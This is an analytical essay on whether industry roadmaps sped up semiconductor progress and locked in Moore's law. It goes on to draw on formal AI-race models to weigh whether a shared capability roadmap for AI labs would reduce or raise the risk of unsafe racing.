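Sources differ on exactly when the pace changed. Flamm puts the move to two-year nodes in 1995, which suits his argument because it gives SEMATECH's new strategy three years to take effect. The 2005 edition of the ITRS moved the change to 1998. If that date is right, prices began to fall faster well before the technology began to advance faster. *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* (Pillai, 2013) starts the fast period in 1990, before any national roadmap existed. The dates of first volume production favour the middle of the decade: 800 nanometres in 1990, 600 in 1993, 350 in 1995, 250 in 1997 and 180 in 1999.

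Pillai measured progress by how fast processors ran standard programs, so changes in profit margins could not distort his results. The performance of Intel's processors grew by 28 per cent a year from 1971 to 1989, by 50 per cent from 1990 to 2000 and by 23 per cent from 2001 to 2008. Between the first two periods, the average time between Intel's new generations of manufacturing equipment fell from 4.35 years to 2.10 years. In his model, growth depends on how often equipment makers introduce better machines and on how well Intel turns extra transistors into speed. He finds that the equipment makers' contribution rose by a factor of 2.13 and Intel's by a factor of 1.24.

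Those two factors multiply to 2.6, but growth rose by a factor of only 1.8. Pillai suggests that memory makers used to get new equipment before Intel did, in which case the 4.35-year figure makes equipment makers look slower than they were. Even so, his result gives some support to the view that the roadmap worked, because it was supposed to help equipment makers. He mentions SEMATECH's coordination as a possible explanation and leaves it to further research.

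Power transistors, rectifiers and the other products in the lower rows of Flamm's price table do not depend on the newest node, so they provide a rough comparison. Their prices also began to fall faster after 1995, by 9 to 13 percentage points a year, compared with about 22 points for microprocessors. Flamm takes this as a sign that faster manufacturing progress benefited the whole industry, and some makers of simpler components may have moved to better equipment. But something unrelated to nodes, such as overcapacity, could also have pushed down all the prices. Memory prices began to collapse in late 1995, after manufacturers had greatly expanded production, and similar pressure could have reached other products, including microprocessors.

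Chip prices can fall because chips cost less to make or because their makers earn less on each one. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups on microprocessors had shrunk substantially. Flamm acknowledges that any change in markups is included in the half of the price decline that he does not attribute to manufacturing, so it distorts his estimate less than it distorts simpler arguments in which the whole decline counts as technical progress.

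Price indexes can also understate progress. US statisticians compare the price of each chip model with the price of the same model a period earlier. If a manufacturer keeps the prices of its old models unchanged and releases a better chip at the same price, this method can miss the improvement. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, point out that the official index for microprocessors had barely fallen in recent years although performance was still improving rapidly. The slowdown in the index roughly coincided with a change in how Intel set its prices. Microprocessors make up about half of US semiconductor production, according to the World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015), so the error matters for the industry's total. The index is therefore a poor guide to when rapid progress ended, because its slowdown reflected Intel's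 pricing policy.

The main limitation of the price data is the lack of a comparison group. Every leading chipmaker in the world had access to the roadmap, and no similar industry went without one over the same years. The prices would look the same whether the roadmap caused the whole change of pace or competition from Korea and Taiwan would have brought about two-year nodes anyway. The roadmap's contribution could therefore be anywhere from nothing to Flamm's 8 to 17 per cent, or perhaps more.

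Flamm wrote in 2004 that it "may be impossible to determine" how much the coordination contributed. He also considered a second explanation, that when a large group of chipmakers announced specific targets, suppliers had good reason to believe the cycle was about to speed up, and their belief may have been enough to make it happen. If the chip industry sped up because its members planned their research together, AI companies that keep their research secret would get little of the benefit. If the announcement was enough, a capability roadmap could speed up AI development even if the companies shared only the dates.

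### Studies of SEMATECH

SEMATECH is easier to evaluate than the roadmap because only some American chipmakers joined it. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) collected 689 yearly financial observations from 1970 to 1993 on 71 US semiconductor firms, including six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members. They compared members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales, controlling for lasting differences between firms, firm age and conditions in each year.

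Irwin and Klenow tested two reasons for having a consortium. It might commit its members to research that benefits everybody but that no single firm would pay for, in which case members should spend more on research. It might also let them share results and avoid repeating one another's work, in which case they could spend less. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, even counting their payments to SEMATECH, and concluded that sharing was the better explanation.

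These savings don't necessarily mean that members' technology improved faster. In the simplest version of Irwin and Klenow's model, members get the same amount of useful research for less money, so their technology would improve at the same rate as before. Irwin and Klenow also looked for effects on profits, investment and productivity, which would have been better evidence about speed, but those results were much less informative. Their method also detects only differences between members and non-members. If SEMATECH helped suppliers build better machines and everyone bought them, the method would attribute the benefit to general conditions that year. It would also miss the benefit of a roadmap that anyone could read.

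Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, describe the estimated cut in spending as small and only marginally statistically significant. They also dispute what it means, arguing that a cut is compatible with either of the two reasons for having a consortium. In standard economic models, firms that coordinate their research spend more if much of the benefit leaks to their rivals, but less if little does.

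The other main evaluation, *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996), used members' own estimates of their gains to calculate their private rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang are wary of these estimates because the companies had never systematically tracked what they gained. Some members declined to guess, and the study counted their gains as zero, which would make the calculated return too low. Irwin and Klenow cite a report that one member, Intel, believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million through better production, in return for contributions of about $17 million a year.

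Flamm and Wang also describe John Horrigan's doctoral dissertation, which examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained strongly, while members that mainly sold chips, such as Intel and Texas Instruments, gained little. Some non-members seemed to benefit too. Investors may have expected chips to become cheaper and buyers to get most of the advantage.

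Neither Irwin and Klenow nor Link and his colleagues could have said much about the two-year cycle, because their data stop in 1993, a year after SEMATECH set itself that goal and several years before the 250-nanometre node arrived early.

### The growing cost of keeping up

The industry was also spending far more on research. In 2001 Doering told the National Academies symposium that chip sales had grown by roughly 15 per cent a year over the long term, to about $200 billion, and that the industry spent about 15 per cent of its sales on research and development. That is about $30 billion a year, of which SEMATECH's original budget of $200 million would have been less than one per cent.

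If the research share had stayed constant, research spending would have doubled every five years and grown about 16-fold in twenty. The number of components on a chip was doubling at a roughly steady rate, so each doubling required many times as much research spending as it had two decades earlier. This is a rough measure because it ignores inflation and includes the cost of designing a growing variety of products. The share probably rose as well, since Irwin and Klenow give 12.3 per cent for American companies that sold chips on the open market in 1989. Putting each new node into production also became expensive. Pillai cites an Intel estimate of $7 billion for the 32-nanometre generation.

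Growing at 15 per cent a year, research spending would have multiplied by about 2.7 between 1992 and 1999, when the cycle shortened. Companies that spent so much more might well have produced new nodes sooner without any roadmap. But some, especially the suppliers, may have spent the money only because the roadmap made them confident that customers would be ready for the result.

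## Whether the roadmaps locked the industry into Moore's law

According to the lock-in claim about Moore's law, the whole industry kept up its pace because companies expected it to. A supplier that expects its customers to keep up spends heavily, which makes it easier for them to do so. The roadmaps are an obvious possible cause, since they published this expectation with dates. Some critics would add that the roadmaps tied the industry to silicon as well as to a rate of progress.

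If a published timetable creates the lock-in, AI companies could avoid it by not publishing one, but if competition creates it, they are already locked in.

### How a prediction became a target

When Moore made his prediction in 1965, he had only a few years of data, which showed the number of components on a chip doubling every year. His article attracted little attention at the time, according to van Gerven (2023), in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*. Carver Mead, a researcher at Caltech who coined the name "Moore's law", did much to spread the idea. He took Moore's latest graphs to universities, electronics companies and the military. He also showed that transistors work better when they are smaller, although most people had assumed the opposite. As new chips stayed close to Moore's trend line, companies began to treat it as a pace they had to match. Moore later called the law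 "something that almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

The standard account is that the industry held itself to Moore's law. The Computer History Museum's *1965* calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, and *A fast-paced march of many silicium innovators*, an article in the trade magazine EPP Europe, describes the industry as marching to a "self-imposed drumbeat".

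Planning around Moore's prediction can't explain the early years, though. Between 1965 and 1975, the number of components on the most complex chips grew about as fast as he had predicted, while hardly anyone was doing such planning. The law reached a general audience only in 1977, when Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, wrote about it in *Science* and *Scientific American*.

By then Moore had revised his predicted rate. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by 1980, because a new kind of memory chip would soon pack its components so tightly that designers would have little left to improve. The new chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, and the slower rate began almost at once. Other people later quoted 18 months. The industry appears to have followed Moore's law more closely than it did, partly because Moore and others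 adjusted the law to fit the industry.

### What Intel stood to gain

In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, the historian Christophe Lécuyer argues that Moore designed the law to push his engineers, sell chips (first at Fairchild Semiconductor, then at Intel) and beat competitors. Because Intel relied on outside suppliers, Moore and his associates also used the roadmaps to set the "direction and cadence of innovation" for the rest of the industry. In Lécuyer's view, their skill in managing the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

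Intel had reasons to want a fast pace. Gargini recalls that in 1989, after Intel had left the memory business, its manufacturing technology was about four years behind that of Japanese companies. Intel decided to introduce a new process every two years. It saved a year per generation by forbidding its factories to change anything in the process the development group handed over. This made its wafers unusually expensive, but its processors earned enough to cover the cost. By 1993 Intel had the highest revenue of any chip company. A company in that position can afford a new generation every two years more easily than its rivals, so it benefits if they have to keep the same pace.

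The dates do not fit well with the idea that Intel used the roadmap to impose its pace. Intel chose the two-year cycle in 1989, but Moore's own committee kept the three-year interval in the 1992 roadmap, and the 1994 edition kept it too. The longer interval may have suited Intel while it was behind, because a company on a two-year cycle gains a year per generation on competitors that take three. Gargini, who became Intel's director of technology strategy in 1996, maintains that Intel lagged in manufacturing technology throughout the 1990s and succeeded by releasing new processors faster. If he is right, Intel gained less from the early roadmaps than Lécuyer's account suggests.

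### Fifteen more years

The planners of the 1994 roadmap assumed that the complexity of chips would keep increasing fourfold every three years for another 15 years. Spencer and Seidel report that many experts challenged this assumption, because maintaining the pace and the cost reductions would be exceedingly difficult. But the planners kept the old rate because they could agree on "no expectation or algorithm for slowing".

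Under the roadmap, the biggest memory chip would grow about a thousandfold, from 64 million bits in 1995 to 64 billion in 2010. The smallest feature would shrink from 350 nanometres to 70, and the cost of a bit would fall by 26 per cent a year, to about an eighty-fifth of its starting value.

This is probably the best documentary evidence of lock-in, since the old rate survived partly because there was no agreed alternative. Anyone who wanted a slower rate had to say how much slower and persuade a committee of competitors to accept it, while nobody had to defend the historical rate in that way.

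But the planners also had good technical reasons for extending the trend. Spencer and Seidel saw no major physical limit for the next 15 to 20 years, and researchers had already demonstrated a working transistor close to the 70-nanometre size. The industry then reached 130 nanometres three years earlier than the roadmap had projected. The committee may have kept Moore's law because it could not agree on anything else, but the law also matched the industry's progress over the next few years better than the doubts about it did.

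### The treadmill

The calls to lengthen the two-year cycle had a financial rationale. Companies had only two-thirds as long to earn back their investment in each node as they would on a three-year cycle, so all of them might make more profit if they slowed down together. Successive roadmaps forecast the longer cycle, but it repeatedly failed to arrive. Flamm called the industry's situation a "technology treadmill".

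His explanation starts with a single company deciding whether to slow down. If it slows down and all its rivals do too, it saves money but gains no advantage over them. If its rivals keep going, they will sell better and cheaper chips. Each node roughly halves the cost of a component, so a company one node behind pays about twice as much to make the same circuit. A company will therefore keep going as long as there is a decent chance that its rivals will.

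A company may keep going even if it thinks all its rivals will probably slow down. Suppose, with invented figures, that slowing down saves a company $1 billion if all its rivals do the same, but costs it $5 billion if any of them doesn't. The company should slow down only if it thinks the chance that they all will is above about 83 per cent. If it has five rivals, each independently 95 per cent likely to slow down, that chance is only 77 per cent (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). The company therefore keeps going, and so do its rivals if they are in the same position.

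The example overstates the prospects of a slowdown, because it leaves out the temptation to get ahead while others slow down. A chipmaker could act on that temptation only to a limited extent, since it needed its suppliers' new machines and could not move much faster than they did. An AI company that develops most of its own methods would be less constrained.

The roadmap did little to change this calculation. Companies could see from it when the industry expected the next node, but none had promised to wait for that date. If they had kept to the roadmap's pace only because it was published, they would have slowed down after the 1999 edition.

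Flamm nevertheless thinks the roadmap helped speed up the industry in the 1990s, and suspects that such an acceleration is hard to curb once under way. The two views are compatible. When a faster pace is announced, it tends to come true because each company has a reason to keep up. If companies expect everyone to slow down, each could save money by doing the same, but it may instead use the chance to pull ahead. AI companies that want to slow down would therefore need more than a shared timetable with later dates. Each would also need good grounds for believing that the others were keeping to it.

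### What competition did without a roadmap

Companies followed Moore's law before they had a roadmap. Flamm writes that they planned around it, even though that schedule did not necessarily maximise their profits, because they believed that all their competitors would follow it and that they had to do the same. Gargini describes the memory chip market of the early 1980s as completely predictable, with the number of bits per chip quadrupling every three years and companies around the world releasing very similar products within a few months of each other.

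Companies that fell behind could lose the market to competitors, as happened with the 64-kilobit memory chip, which came to market around 1980. Most American manufacturers tried to use the new chip to get a head start on the next generation, and their ambitious designs ran into trouble. Japanese companies instead improved their existing 16-kilobit designs. They reached the market almost two years before most of the Americans and controlled it by the time the American chips were ready. In earlier years, only a few firms, mostly American, could make the most advanced memory chips, so if several of them were late, the whole generation was late. With more competitors in more countries, at least one was likely to be on time.

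The industry had no shared roadmap then, and the penalty for being late was already as harsh as any Flamm describes. Competition could apparently keep companies to the three-year pace without a published timetable. If the roadmap added to the lock-in, it probably did so among suppliers. A chipmaker could judge its rivals' pace from their products, but a company developing a resist or a lens had to commit money years before those products appeared. A date that its main customers had all helped set was a much better guide for that investment than a trend line.

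### The learning-curve reply

Walden Rhines, the former head of the chip-design software company Mentor Graphics, thinks the debate about prophecy misses the real cause. As van Gerven explains his argument, companies in most manufacturing industries use labour and materials more efficiently as they gain experience. On a learning curve, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Rhines plotted the cost of an electronic switch against the number ever produced, both on logarithmic scales, and got a straight line that runs from vacuum tubes through single transistors to integrated circuits. The trend therefore began well before Moore's article. On this view, the fall in costs was inevitable, and Moore merely noticed part of it.

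The long history counts against the view that belief in Moore's law caused all the progress. But a learning curve does not determine how much costs fall in a year. If each doubling of total output cuts the cost by 30 per cent, the cost falls by 30 per cent a year when total output doubles every year, but by only 16 per cent a year when it doubles every two years (0.7^0.5 ≈ 0.84). How quickly it doubles depends on how much companies invest and how much customers buy, and both depend partly on what people expect. Van Gerven allows for this when he says the pace might depend on the society in which the technology develops.

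The straight line is also weaker evidence than it looks. If costs fall and output grows at steady rates, even for unrelated reasons, a plot of one against the other on logarithmic scales will be straight. Cheaper switches also lead people to buy more of them, so falling costs cause some of the growth in output. Rhines may be right that costs would have fallen without Moore, but his graph cannot show that they would have fallen as quickly.

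### Waiting games and silicon

In *Why aren't they locked in waiting games?*, Le Masson, Weil, Hatchuel and Cogez ask why semiconductor companies did not get stuck waiting for one another. They see the ITRS as a case of "unlocking rules", which free companies from such waiting.

The thinning insulation inside transistors looks like a waiting game of this kind. Mead calculated in 1971 that too much current would leak through the layer once it thinned to about 5 nanometres. Gargini recalls that by 1991 Moore was asking what the industry would do about it, and that nobody was willing to act. The international roadmap, which Gargini credits with mobilising the money, began in 1998. Seven years of inaction followed by large research programmes is roughly what one would expect if the roadmap had ended a waiting game. The change to 300-millimetre wafers is a counterexample, because chipmakers had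 a shared date for it and still waited when business turned bad.

A roadmap can convince suppliers that the others will be ready on the planned date, so they stop waiting for one another. The same belief can create lock-in, because it makes it harder for anyone to depart from the plan. This is most dangerous where the plan leaves something out. The 1992 roadmap covered only CMOS, the standard way of building transistors on a silicon chip, and left out other materials. Two decades later the priorities were much the same. According to *Industry-Wide Technology Road Mapping in Double Unknown*, the ITRS's main focus had been, and still was, continuing Moore's law.

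The roadmap did not choose silicon, however. In the 1970s, chipmakers were using at least 11 different families of logic circuit. Most of them failed beyond a certain level of complexity, and by the early 1980s the industry had largely settled on the family that includes CMOS. Showing that the roadmap then caused a harmful lock-in would require an example of a better technology that lost money or attention because the roadmap excluded it, and there is no such example in the evidence here. The clearest drawback was that the planners were slow to look beyond making chip features smaller. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reports that they eventually reorganised the roadmap around applications such as smartphones and small servers, after concluding that their existing method was "unable to capture the entire evolution of the current semiconductor industry".

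### The slowdown as a test

These explanations lead to different expectations about when progress should slow down:

| If the pace depended mainly on | It should slow down when | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in the roadmap | The roadmap gives later dates | Companies ignored the later date for 130 nanometres |
| Fear of rivals | Few companies can afford the next node | The pace held in the 2000s and slowed after most companies had dropped out |
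| Learning from production | Total output takes longer to double | Counts of transistors per chip cannot show this |
| Physics and cost | The next step becomes too hard or too expensive | Processor speeds stalled in 2003–04, and shrinking slowed later |

The stall in processor speeds is a clearer test than the later slowdown because little else changed at the same time. After heat became a limit in 2003–04, speeds rose much more slowly, although the same companies were still competing and working from the same roadmap. Chip features, which heat did not limit, kept shrinking every two years. Expectation and competition could therefore keep up the pace only where it was physically possible.

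Shrinking transistors later ran into physical limits and rising costs. imec's *Smaller, better, faster*, from the Belgian research centre that built the new transistor prototypes, describes a "scaling wall", where parts of the transistor approach the size of atoms and quantum effects begin to interfere with how the chip works. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) puts the cost of an advanced factory at $10 billion to $20 billion, and that of a single lithography machine of the newest kind at more than $400 million. Under Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb, the cost of a factory doubles every four years, so it is 32 times as high after twenty years. Chip sales growing at their long-term rate of 15 per cent a year would be only about 16 times as high, so the same share of sales would pay for about half as many leading factories.

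Some people in the industry still believed in Moore's law after the pace had slowed. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, declared the law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, the head of Intel, called it "alive and well". The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* suggests that they may have disagreed because people use the term so loosely. Both men also had products to sell. Intel had as strong an interest as any company in keeping up the pace, but that interest and its belief in the law were not enough to do so. By Lécuyer's account, its dominance had ended in the mid-2010s.

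The slowdown therefore counts against the strongest version of the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the pace continues for as long as people believe in it. It is much weaker evidence about how far belief helped while faster progress was still physically possible. The effects of physics and competition are also hard to separate, because rising costs forced companies to stop competing as the technology became harder to improve.

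The shared roadmap ended in the same decade, and some people see its end as a cause of later trouble. *New Roadmap for Microelectronics* (2025), a conference paper introducing a new industry plan, says the end of the ITRS left a void and "years of disjointed efforts". It may be right about the lack of coordination, although people proposing a new roadmap have a reason to stress what happened without one. But the heat problem and the rise in factory costs began well before the last ITRS edition.

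## What formal models of races imply for a shared roadmap

Chipmakers kept up their pace of development because each feared that its rivals would keep advancing. A published schedule might ease the same fear among AI labs, but whether they would then slow down depends on what a lab gains by racing while its rival holds back.

In a simple model of a race, two labs each choose to go slow or fast without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are invented and measure how good each outcome is for one lab, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. The game is the same for the other lab.

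| | Rival goes slow | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Lab goes slow | 4 | 0 |
| Lab goes fast | 3 (first version) or 5 (second version) | 2 |

Suppose a lab's payoff is 4 if both labs go slow, 3 if it races against a slow rival, 2 if both race, and 0 if it goes slow while its rival races. If the lab thinks its rival will go slow with probability p, its average payoff is 4p from going slow and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Going slow is therefore better if p is above two-thirds. A lab that puts the chance at 50 per cent will race (2.5 against 2), and one that puts it at 80 per cent will go slow (3.2 against 2.8). A shared schedule can therefore change the outcome without changing the payoffs, if the labs believe it. It can also make the outcome worse, because ambitious dates give each lab a reason to expect the other to race.

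Suppose instead that racing against a slow rival has a payoff of 5. The expected payoff from going fast is then 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p. This is more than the 4p from going slow even when p is 1, so a lab will race even if it is certain its rival will go slow. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which both labs would be better off if both went slow, but neither will. A schedule alone would not change either lab's choice, but a penalty of 2 for racing alone would turn this game into the first one.

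*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reaches a similar result for a voluntary industry accord without penalties. In its model, labs choose what share of their computing power to spend on research, and the accord does not slow the race because it leaves that choice to each lab. A roadmap that listed dates without limiting what labs do would also fail to slow the race.

### Which game the labs are playing

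In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so", and Amodei agreed that he would prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these answers to suggest that each firm would like to slow down if its rivals did the same. But the answers fit both versions of the game, since a joint pause beats a joint race in both. To tell the versions apart, we would need to know whether a lab would keep to the pause if it could break it unnoticed.

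In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) work out what this depends on. In their model, two firms choose their speed of development at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

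When the risk of disaster is low, both firms earn more if they both race than if they both keep pace with safety research ("pacing"), so neither would gain from a slower schedule. When the risk is high, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour in which no firm can do better by changing only its own. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria, as in the first version of the two-lab game. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, two evenly matched firms each earn 0.40, relative to their initial profits, if both pace, and 0.34 if both race. But a leader that slows down for a while as its rival keeps racing earns 1.5 per cent less than if it had kept racing too.

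When firms can see each other's progress, the prisoner's dilemma largely disappears from this model, because a firm that breaks away sets off a race at once. The dilemma returns when firms can develop models in secret. The longer a rival takes to find out, the bigger the lead a firm can build first. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing breaks down once this delay is long enough, even though both firms would prefer to keep pacing. How long a lab can race unobserved therefore partly determines whether the payoff is 3 or 5. A capability roadmap would shorten that time only if labs also reported where they stood on it and others could check the reports.

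### Racing to the precipice

Reporting has a drawback in the best-known model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

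In one formal model of an AI race, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so at an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the three scenarios work out as follows.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both teams choose complete safety and the probability of disaster is zero. Reducing safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, since 0.1 is a twentieth of the range of 2. But the team would already win half the time, and in those cases it would now face an extra 10 per cent risk of disaster, a loss of 5 points that cancels the gain.

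If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, weaker teams take fewer precautions. A team's safety level is half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 takes a quarter of the possible precautions. The overall probability of disaster is one in three.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the result depends on the gap between them. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety and still win. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, because any higher level would give its rival a reason to cut corners and overtake it. If the teams are level, none of them takes any precautions. The overall probability of disaster is five in twelve.

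Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also give the results for other settings:

| Probability of disaster | No information | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

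In the last row, where skill matters little and the teams are not bitter enemies, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, an exception to the rule that more information means more danger. Other factors can also matter more than disclosure. Halving the enmity between two teams that know everything about each other cuts the risk by 19 percentage points, whereas hiding their capabilities from each other cuts it by 8. With five teams, knowing rivals' capabilities makes almost no difference to the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that dividing the same resources among more firms increases both speed and risk.

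In this model, a capability roadmap could raise the risk of disaster even if, like the chip roadmaps, it gave dates for the whole industry and named no companies. Armstrong and colleagues explain the no-information case by saying that AI developers know what resources they have but not how hard AI is or which routes lead there, so they don't know their own capability in the sense that matters to the model. A roadmap that answered those questions would move teams from the first column to the second, and in the top row this would raise the probability of disaster from zero to one in three. If the labs then published their positions on the roadmap, they would move to the third column.

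This prediction depends on some strong assumptions: precautions always reduce performance, the team with the best score always wins, there is a single dangerous moment, and teams choose their safety levels once, without negotiating. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the last limitation, noting that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree on something safer.

### Luck and information

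Research also involves luck, so a weaker team sometimes finds the answer first. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier model but applies it to two states, and a higher score improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.2 points wins 55 per cent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88 per cent if it is 10.

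More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to help a state win. Knowing nothing is still at least as safe as knowing one's own capability. But Emery-Xu and colleagues differ from Armstrong and colleagues on public information. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close cut back drastically on safety. In the main simulation, public information is safer than private information when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. The difference need not be large. For the same settings without luck, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent with either public or private information.

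Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public figures might have prevented this buildup. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, was public and showed that the two countries were close, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it. The missile case is also about how many weapons a country built rather than how carefully it built them.

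A roadmap could also make a race more decisive, although Emery-Xu and colleagues treat decisiveness as fixed. They associate high decisiveness with clarity about how effort turns into success, which a good roadmap provides. In their main example, the atomic bomb, estimates from 1939 and 1940 of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take, and it vastly increased its spending. A detailed capability roadmap for AI might have a similar effect, and so create the conditions in which publishing each lab's position is most dangerous.

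A shared roadmap could also bring weaker competitors back into the race. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader, provided that the two are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A roadmap that showed laggards which methods worked would help them catch up.

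Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks because they fear being left behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster and paid more at first but built up a private risk. The researchers set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. They concluded that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which attitudes to risk alone could not explain. If labs behave like the participants, a lab that falls behind the dates in a shared roadmap may neglect safety even if no rival is close to winning. However, the results may not apply to labs, because the participants were playing a game and companies have boards and lawyers.

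*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, complicates the usual case for transparency. It considers two firms that would both like to stop, but each fears that the other never will. The firms might agree to stop on a common date, which a shared schedule could supply. But if each can quickly find out whether the other has stopped, each is tempted to keep going until it learns that the other has. In one example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival would ever stop. Stopping together can still work if news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to reach its rival. If the news arrives faster, the agreement fails because each firm waits for the other to stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about 0.6 units.

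The 8 per cent is far below the two-thirds needed in the two-lab game because Fudenberg and Koh assume that continuing is very dangerous compared with the value of getting profits sooner. So how much trust a schedule has to create depends heavily on how dangerous the labs think racing is. The example also suggests that occasional progress reports could be worse than no reports or very prompt ones.

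### A clear path can start a sprint

Levin and Maas (2020) argue in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a race can be set off when the path to a technology becomes clear. Their argument, which uses no equations, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at every cognitive task.

The argument depends on how easily people can divide a problem into parts, which Levin and Maas call its surface area. If the US government had spent 40 per cent of national income on military nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend the money on. Ten years later, scientists had divided the problem into tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that different teams could work on at the same time, so more money could speed up the work. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each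 used about 0.4 per cent of US national income, equivalent to about $80 billion a year when Levin and Maas were writing.

They use "runway" to mean the period in which such a crash programme could succeed. Before it begins, governments can cooperate on AI without giving up much, since breaking an agreement would bring only modest near-term advantages. Once they see a runway, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each may reason that "if we can sprint to AGI, so can the other side" and start at once, even if it is unsure that the runway exists and never wanted AGI for aggressive purposes. In the two-lab game, the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, and trust in the rival falls at the same time.

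The chip roadmaps had much of what Levin and Maas would look for in a runway, including separate working groups and competing approaches to the hardest problems. But nobody in the chip industry had to worry that faster progress would give one country power over the others. A similar roadmap for AI capabilities would give governments a list of things to fund.

Publishing a roadmap does not by itself create a runway, though, because scientists have to make the discoveries first. A shared document would matter most if each lab knew only some of the steps, or if governments had not realised how much the labs knew. Governments can also start far too early, as the US defence research agency DARPA did when it spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on a programme aimed at what would now be called AGI.

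Despite their warning, Levin and Maas want researchers to publish measures of how close the field is to a runway, which they call a "roadmap to the roadmap". They think this is safer than leaving governments to guess in private, because it would give other people time to prepare. Their proposed signs include how well researchers have defined the remaining problems, how predictably more computing power improves performance, how quickly experiments give results, and whether labs suddenly raise far more money. In 2020 they thought the runway had probably not begun, partly because no AI lab had secured a few billion dollars a year. The leading labs now raise far more than that, which suggests the runway has begun, at least by this measure.

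It may be hard to measure how close AI research is to a runway without helping to build one. A list of the remaining problems, marked to show which are nearly solved, is already much of a roadmap. Levin and Maas admit that their criteria have to be vague, because complete criteria would already reveal how close AGI is.

### The case for racing

A state may think it has to reach AGI first if a rival is going to race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument in its strongest form before rejecting it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. It also assumes that at least one rival is racing or will be, and that it matters greatly who gets this power, because an authoritarian state might use it to make its rule permanent.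 On this view, agreements offer little reassurance. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful".

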